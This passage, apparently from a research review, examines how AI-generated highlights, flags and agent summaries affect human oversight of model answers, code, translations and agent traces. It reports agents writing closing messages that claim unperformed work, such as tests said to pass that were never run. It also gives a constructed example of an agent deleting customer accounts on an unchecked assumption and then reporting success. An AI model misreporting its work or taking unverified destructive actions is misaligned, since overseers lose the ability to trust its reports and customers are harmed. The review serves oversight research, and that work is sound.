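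With these error rates, the gain from such highlights on right answers outweighs the loss on wrong ones only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The researchers estimate an average gain of 3.3 percentage points across 17 standard test sets. The models they used were right at least 80% of the time on most of these sets. The estimate assumes that people would treat answers as they did in the experiment, where half were wrong.

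Overall accuracy can also rise while the overseer accepts more wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, then out of every 100 of its answers, students without highlights would accept about 2.8 wrong ones and students with highlights about 4.5. If the overseer's main job is to catch the model's mistakes, they do that job worse with highlights.

### Misdirection or persuasion?

The highlights might have led students into errors by drawing their attention away from the text that would have exposed the mistake, as an invalid cue does in visual search. Or the highlights might have made the answer more convincing wherever the students looked.

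The researchers give examples of accepted wrong answers that fit each explanation. In one, the question was how many field goals a player had kicked in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". A student who relied on the highlights could easily have missed the third.

In another example, the model had to work out how long a fog bank would take to cover a city. It highlighted the right facts and chose the right calculation, but gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights did not obscure any relevant information in the question. They may have helped students confirm that the numbers came from the question, and some students may have treated that as a check of the whole answer.

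Students could have stopped early for either reason, so the time saved doesn't show which one applied. Inspectors in the chocolate experiments who found nothing overruled the AI, but students who found no mistake would naturally accept its answer. Stopping early can therefore look like too little reliance on AI in the chocolate task and too much in this one.

An experiment could separate the explanations by adding a group that sees highlights on irrelevant words, which would distract readers without supporting the answer. The nearest equivalent is the uninformative highlights that Ramírez and colleagues tested. Those had a small effect, which favours the persuasion explanation, but the workers were not given a model's answer to check, so the comparison is indirect.

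Highlights do not always persuade people. In a study of tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured how often people were wrong when the AI's suggestion was right. Written reasoning reduced these errors, but highlights within the text had no notable effect.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared explanations from people and machines. They showed 136 participants eight questions each. Every question came with a source text of 125 to 175 words and an answer supposedly from an AI, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged right answers correctly in 515 of 544 cases (95%), but wrong answers in only 283 of 544 (52%).

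These totals include people who saw no explanation, so they don't show that explanations caused the errors. In the part of the study that tested highlights, people who saw none judged 79% of answers correctly, compared with 72% for people who saw highlights that other people had made to explain their own answers, and 81% for people who saw one of the two kinds of machine highlight. None of the differences were statistically significant, but with about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a harmful effect of several percentage points.

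The human highlights on wrong answers came from people who had made the same mistake, so the highlighted text seemed to support the wrong answer. Participants found human highlights more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, which marked scattered words. They also took longer with the machine highlights that had the 81% result. Pafla and colleagues suggest that these unhelpful highlights led people to check the answers more carefully.

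People who trusted the AI more made more errors (trust and performance correlated at −0.38), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). These results may largely reflect the design, since anyone inclined to accept the AI's answers will do badly when half of them are wrong. Still, the results are a reason not to choose highlights by how helpful users rate them.

### Warning highlights in code

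Warning highlights should be less likely to make a wrong answer persuasive, because they mark places the reader should doubt, but they can still draw attention away from errors elsewhere.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two kinds of warning highlight on computer code. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs written by an AI, one without highlights and one with each kind of highlight. They had ten minutes per program.

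One kind of highlight marked tokens (words or pieces of words) that the AI had given a low probability as it wrote the code. The other marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. To choose these, the researchers had six other programmers correct each program beforehand, then marked every token that at least four of them had changed. These highlights were therefore much better than a tool could produce for code that nobody had yet corrected.

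The low-probability highlights had almost no effect. A low probability often means only that the AI had several acceptable options, such as different names for a variable. When programmers saw no highlights, they changed about 23% of the tokens that this method would have marked, compared with 21% of all tokens. When they saw the highlights, they changed 26% of the marked tokens. One participant described the highlights as noise and ignored them.

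Programmers took 8.6 minutes on average with the edit-based highlights, 9.6 with the low-probability ones and 9.3 with none. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlights was clearly significant. Their programs passed 50% of the tests with edit-based highlights, 30% with low-probability ones and 38% with none, but these differences were not significant. Highlighting tokens raised the share that programmers changed from about 47% to 65%.

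By a rough estimate, the edit-based highlights had little effect on how much unmarked code programmers changed. Programmers left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. This difference doesn't show that the highlights made them neglect the rest of the code, because the 79.3% figure includes the tokens most in need of correction. Removing those tokens, using the study's overall rates, gives roughly 87% for the rest of the code without highlights.

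In one program, making the marked correction was not enough. The program converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero, which the edit-based highlights marked. Deleting the zero made it pass every test the programmers could run, but it still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with these highlights submitted code with this problem, compared with three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with the edit-based highlights submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes with low-probability highlights and 7.5 with none. This could be a sign of early quitting, but the groups are far too small to tell. The tests may also have reassured people more than the highlights did.

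### Warning highlights in translation

The *QE4PE* experiment had more material and more experienced participants. In the main task, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. For each language, three translators worked without highlights, and three worked with each of the following kinds:

- Consensus highlights marked words that at least two of three other translators had changed.
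- Trained-detector highlights came from a program that had learned from human error markings.
- Uncertainty highlights marked words on which the translation model itself was unsure.

The researchers compared edits by translators who saw each kind of highlight with edits to the same text by translators who saw none. The table gives the percentage of characters edited. The figures for text outside the highlights are calculated from ratios in the study.

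| | Inside, highlights shown | Inside, not shown | Outside, highlights shown | Outside, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, consensus | 26 | 28 | 6 | 11 |
| Dutch, trained detector | 24 | 28 | 7 | 12 |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20 | 22 | 8 | 12 |
| Italian, consensus | 37 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Italian, trained detector | 28 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25 | 11 | 11 | 4 |

The Dutch results look like a cueing cost. Translators with highlights edited about as much of the marked text as those without, but about half to two thirds as much of the unmarked text. In the Italian results, translators with highlights instead edited far more of both than those without.

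Each group had only three people, so these differences may partly reflect personal habits. Even without highlights, the Dutch translators edited 14% of all characters and the Italian translators edited 5%. Translators also change wording for style, so not every edit corrects an error. Reviewers' ratings of the finished translations did not differ much between the kinds of highlight.

The researchers planted 13 serious mistakes, such as removing "no" from "no significant differences", to measure missed errors directly. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these mistakes than translators without highlights. The uncertainty highlights marked all 13, and the other kinds marked most of them. The overall gain therefore comes largely from marked mistakes and is weak evidence about unmarked ones.

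Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some said that after noticing unmarked errors, they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. That is a sensible response to an unreliable cue, but it gives up the time highlights are supposed to save. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster.

### How often detectors mark the right words

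Whether a warning highlight is useful depends on how often marked text is wrong and how often wrong text is marked. For the *SpanUQ* method, independent reviewers checked 291 phrases with high uncertainty scores and judged 77.7% to be factually wrong. If all these phrases were highlighted, more than a fifth of the highlights would mark text that the reviewers did not judge to be wrong.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six datasets in which people had marked false or unsupported phrases in AI-written text, such as summaries, translations and answers to questions. A detector based on the language model GPT-5-mini marked all or part of 7,542 of the 10,066 phrases, or 74.9%. This is almost exactly the validity of Moher and colleagues' reliable circles, which people had learned to trust, missing many targets elsewhere.

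The detector may be better than that figure suggests. Huang and Lane used another model, GPT-5.4, to classify the missed phrases, and it attributed 64% of them to human labelling mistakes. If that is correct, the detector found about 89% of the other phrases. But nobody checked the classifications by hand, and some of the phrases the detector found may also have been labelling mistakes. GPT-5-mini is also small and no longer new, so stronger models may do better.

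Other work suggests that labelling mistakes may be common. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts reviewed a sample of phrases that annotators had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half of them. The researchers suspect that annotators marked statements they couldn't quickly find in a long source text.

Marking part of a phrase is also an easy standard to meet. When the detector marked too much, it went over by 23 words on average, and when it marked too little, it fell short by 31. On the stricter F1 measure, which compares the marked words, it scored about 0.5. Some of this mismatch comes from the annotators, who often mark a whole phrase when only a small part of it is wrong, as *Enoki* (2026) points out. A few extra marked words hardly matter to an overseer, but if a mark covers most of a paragraph, the overseer still has to do much of the search.

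### Where text stops resembling visual search

Applying cueing research to AI highlights requires several assumptions that are doubtful for text, including that finding an error is harder than recognising it. People normally read in order, so they will reach an unmarked error without having to search for it. The last line also gives them a natural place to stop, which an image lacks. Misplaced highlights should therefore do less harm to careful readers of short texts than to people searching images. In longer texts, people may skim from one highlight to the next, which would make reading more like visual search. The time savings in Ramírez and colleagues' experiments suggest that some participants skimmed this way.

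Reading a highlighted passage also may not be enough to tell whether it contains an error. An invented reference looks just like a real one until someone looks it up. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewed AI answers to questions about scholarly papers. They rarely noticed false citation details without prompting, and one did so only because the AI got the expert's own name wrong. When given a list of errors to look for, five experts found false citation details. A highlight can prompt someone to check a citation, but they need an outside source to tell whether it is right.

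Omissions are harder still, because there may be no text to mark. Huang and Lane's benchmark covers only phrases that appear in the AI's response, so it doesn't count leaving out an important fact as an error. A highlight can sometimes mark the words beside a gap, but only if the omission makes those words look suspicious. The uncertainty highlights did this when the planted mistake was a missing "no".

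Accurate highlights can fail when the error is an omission, as in this constructed example. A clinic's notice reads: "We open at 9 on weekdays. We are closed on public holidays. Monday 4 May is a public holiday." Someone asks when the clinic opens on 4 May, and a language model replies: "4 May is a Monday, and the clinic opens at 9 on weekdays, so it opens at 9."

Evidence highlights on "Monday 4 May" and "open at 9 on weekdays" would be faithful if the model relied on those words. Both facts are also true, so a reader who checked them would find nothing wrong. A warning highlight on "it opens at 9" would mark the false conclusion, but the reader might look for "9" in the notice, find it and dismiss the warning.

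In this example, the unhighlighted part of the notice is the most useful to check, because evidence highlights also show which facts the model didn't use. The same is true of the third field goal in the *HoT* example. Readers might therefore catch some omissions if they were told to read the unhighlighted text before accepting an answer. But the extra reading would use up some of the time that highlights save, and it wouldn't help with errors such as the fog-bank calculation, where the model used all the right facts.

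## Studies of people checking code and agent actions

An error in a program is usually in a specific place, such as a line that uses base 8 instead of base 16, so a flag on that line works much like a cue in a search experiment. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files and running commands, and leaves a record (a trace) of dozens of steps. Its error may be spread over several steps, or may be a step it never took. No experiment seems to have varied how often a highlight in such a trace was on the wrong step, so the evidence about agents is indirect.

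### Code reviews written by a machine

In code review, a programmer reads someone else's code and comments on anything that should change before it goes into use. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when reviewers start from a machine-written review. They planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to the base-8 bug, in Java and Python versions of six short programs. Twenty-nine people with professional experience wrote 72 reviews, 24 from each of three starting points: no review, a review by the language model GPT-4, and a supposedly machine-written review that listed every planted issue.

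| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found in a typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

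People who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the planted issues more serious than the extra ones GPT-4 raised (2.2 versus 1.6 on a three-point scale).

Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrated on the flagged places, but the study recorded where people commented, not where they looked. Everyone who reviewed a program with GPT-4's help received the same review and kept most of it, so their comments would overlap even if they had read all the code. There is better evidence that these reviewers searched less: they added only about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 for people who started without a review. But some of that difference may be issues they would have found themselves if GPT-4 hadn't already listed them.

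GPT-4's flags could have made reviewers miss many more of the unflagged defects, or no more at all. GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted issues on average. If reviewers kept all of those and ended up with 50%, they found only about 14% of the issues that GPT-4 had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). If unaided reviewers would have found half of those missed issues, the flags lowered detection of them by 36 points, more than the 25-point loss in Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe's letter search. But if GPT-4 flagged only issues that people find anyway, unaided reviewers would also have found 14% of the rest, and the flags made no difference to them. The true loss is probably in between, since software and people tend to miss the same things, as they did in mammography.

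Reviewers showed no sign of finishing early. If anything, they took longer when they were given a review, though the differences in time were not significant. The experiment varied how complete the flags were, not how often they pointed to the wrong place. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones would probably flag more of the planted issues.

A single comment seems to do less harm than a whole review might. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which reviewers saw an existing comment about one bug. The comment did not make them overlook other kinds of bug, and it sometimes reminded them of problems they don't usually look for.

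Fregnan and colleagues' experiment shows that reviewers attend to code unevenly even without flags. They asked 106 developers to review five files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last, and swapped the two files for half of the participants. The odds of finding one of the bugs were 64% lower when its file came last, but position made no difference for the other. A flag in a late file might therefore draw attention to code that reviewers would otherwise neglect, as well as cause them to neglect other code.

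### Flagged lines in debugging

Debugging research comes closer to varying cue validity. Fault-localisation tools rank the lines of a program by how strongly they are associated with failing tests. *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, by Xia, Bao and colleagues, divided 36 professionals into three groups, which had an accurate tool, a mediocre tool or no tool. Both tools saved a significant amount of time. According to the survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), most of the developers looked at the ranked list before reading the code or the tests.

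So people followed the flags, and even mediocre flags helped on balance. This is only partly reassuring for oversight. Someone who is debugging knows that there is a fault and can rerun the failing test to check a fix. They may waste time on a correct line that was flagged, but they won't conclude from it that the program is sound. An overseer often doesn't know whether there is a fault and has no such test to run.

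Other studies found less benefit. In *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (2016), a study with 207 participants and 17 debugging tasks, ranked lists tended not to make people more efficient. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) gave 20 developers either the location of a fault or some possible explanations of it. The locations didn't help, but the explanations made developers six times more likely to succeed. The hard part was evidently understanding the fault, and a location cue does little to help with that.

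Even in code, an error can lack a precise location. *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021) cites an analysis of three software projects in which programmers fixed fewer than 40% of bugs by changing a single line.

### An error with no single place

In a constructed example, a company asks an agent to delete the test accounts from its customer database, and the agent takes 40 steps. At step 6, it sees that some accounts have the status code 0 and assumes that this means "test account". The code actually means that the customer has paused their subscription. The agent then writes a script and builds a list of every account with that code. At step 31, it deletes the 214 accounts on the list without looking up the code or opening a few accounts to see whose they are. In the last nine steps, it tidies up and reports success.

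If software highlights step 31, the highlight is neither valid nor invalid in the cueing sense. A careful look at the step reveals only a correct command that deletes exactly the accounts on the list. But customers lose their accounts at that step, and blocking it would have prevented the harm.

Changing the definition of the target doesn't solve the problem. A tool that always marks the harmful action has a validity of 100% if the target is that action, but 0% on cases like this one if the target is the first mistake, which was at step 6. If the target is the missing check, there is no step to mark, so validity is undefined. Nobody can calculate a break-even validity for such a tool without first choosing a definition.

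The highlight's effect on an overseer depends on the question they ask about it. An overseer who asks whether the command matches the list will find nothing wrong and may approve the work. If they instead ask how the agent knew that these were test accounts, they will trace the list back to step 6 and then have to look up the code outside the trace. In that case, the highlight is a useful place to start a search, even though the error isn't visible there.

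Researchers who label failed agent runs have had to set rules for answering the same question. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers identified the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of success. In the example, that would be step 6. The labelling rules in *ROSS* (2026) treat a missing action separately from other errors because it has no text to mark.

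Software also struggles to find the step that people labelled. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) includes a test on 29 failed runs by teams of agents. GPT-4o, another old model, named the right agent in 60% of cases but the right step in only 7%. Newer models may do better, but highlights with this level of accuracy would be wrong far more often than the unreliable circles in Moher and colleagues' experiment.

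### Displays for checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, people used the agent's existing display, a long trace of actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

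The second study compared three summaries of finished agent runs. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

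For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. New participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers based the checklist marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement could have a green tick when the agent had not met it.

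| | Original display | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy differed only because people rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one. So the new display helped people catch errors faster but didn't help them catch more, and it made them more confident about the errors they missed.

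Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks on unmet requirements may explain the added confidence. But they did not vary whether the ticks and highlights were correct, so their study cannot show the effect of misplaced ones.

A display can sometimes make a missing step visible. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to judge finished agent runs in an ordinary chat window, with or without a diagram of the steps. People judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. But every run contained an error, so a display that only made people more suspicious would have produced the same result.

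In one task, the agent should have written a list of non-fiction books to a third sheet but never did. All five people with the diagram realised something was wrong, compared with four of six without it. One pointed out that "there should be a third branch." In another task, the agent read a list of old reviews but didn't use it to filter out duplicates. Only two of six people noticed with the diagram, and none of five without it. In the first task, the diagram helped people see where the missing step belonged, because they knew to expect three branches. In the database example, a diagram would help only if the overseer expected the agent to look up the code.

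Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, found that a better display cut the time per question about a trace from 145 to 90 seconds and raised accuracy from 80% to 93%. But their eight participants knew what they were looking for, which made their task easier than an overseer's search for an unknown error.

### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

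People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of these 71 failures, people made at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but often not one that could expose the defect. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant. Even with a highlight on the right line, an overseer might still have to do most of the work of choosing a revealing test and interpreting the result.

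A passing check resembles the absence of marks on the mammograms where readers missed many cancers, because both indirectly suggest that no target is present. But every participant had the checks, so the experiment can't show how many defects people missed because of them. Neither Dissanayake and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the validity of a highlight.

The gaze data don't fill this gap. The analysis measured how often and how far people's eyes moved, and found no reliable sign that they were about to miss a fault. Unlike the eye tracking in the chocolate experiments, it didn't measure whether people looked at the fault.

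A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the pattern is real, one success may be enough to restore an overseer's trust.

### Summaries written by the agent

In cueing experiments, people can always search the rest of the display, but someone who delegates work to an agent may read only the closing message the agent writes. In the database example, that message might be "Deleted 214 test accounts", which states the assumption from step 6 as fact and includes no steps for the reader to search.

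*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with automatic logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. That figure is low mostly because the messages are short. A typical message made four claims about a session of 59 actions, and the method matched each claim to at most one action, so "updated all the tests" would count as a single action however many files it covered.

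The messages' content is more worrying than their length. One agent reported that all tests had passed when the log showed that it had only searched the test files. The researchers checked by hand 99 of the claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, and found a supporting action for only 36. Because of how they chose the sample, this is not an estimate of how often agents make unsupported claims.

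Messages also tended to shift towards the agent's original plan when its actions departed from that plan. The correlation was 0.55 across 2,327 sessions, though the measure sorted actions into only six broad types. An overseer who relies on the messages may therefore be least likely to learn of large changes of plan.

No one read the messages as part of this study, so their effect on overseers remains unmeasured. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe one suggestive case, in which a participant believed, based on a log entry, that the agent had added three items to a food order when the browser showed only two.

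### What survives of the cueing model

The cueing model fails for agents when an error has no single location, when the error is a missing step, when checking a step takes real work, and when the agent's summary replaces the record. Researchers have measured some of these problems, including how often people notice certain missing steps, how much of the log a summary covers, and how long checking takes. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers needed about 8 to 12 minutes per run, or roughly 50 runs in an eight-hour day. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages, so the researchers had a language model suggest likely errors before people read the runs. These suggestions worked like highlights, but the annotators had to verify each one and could mark an earlier decision as the critical step.

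The cueing model predicts that people will pay less attention to unmarked steps, whether or not the error has a single location. In code review, the evidence is the narrower spread of comments in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. For agents, it comes mainly from observation and interviews. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people who watched an agent operate a website tended to follow what it was doing and miss manipulative designs outside its immediate path. The agent's current action seems to have drawn their attention much as a cue does, although nobody had added a highlight. The study did not measure how much more they would have noticed without an agent to watch.

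The second prediction is that people will stop checking early once the highlighted steps look sound. This is plausible when a full check takes ten minutes, but the evidence is weak. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed a silent defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, and the study had no highlights that could have caused anyone to stop. To test the prediction, researchers would need to give people the same faulty trace, either with a highlight on a sound step or with no highlight, and record which steps they open before they decide.
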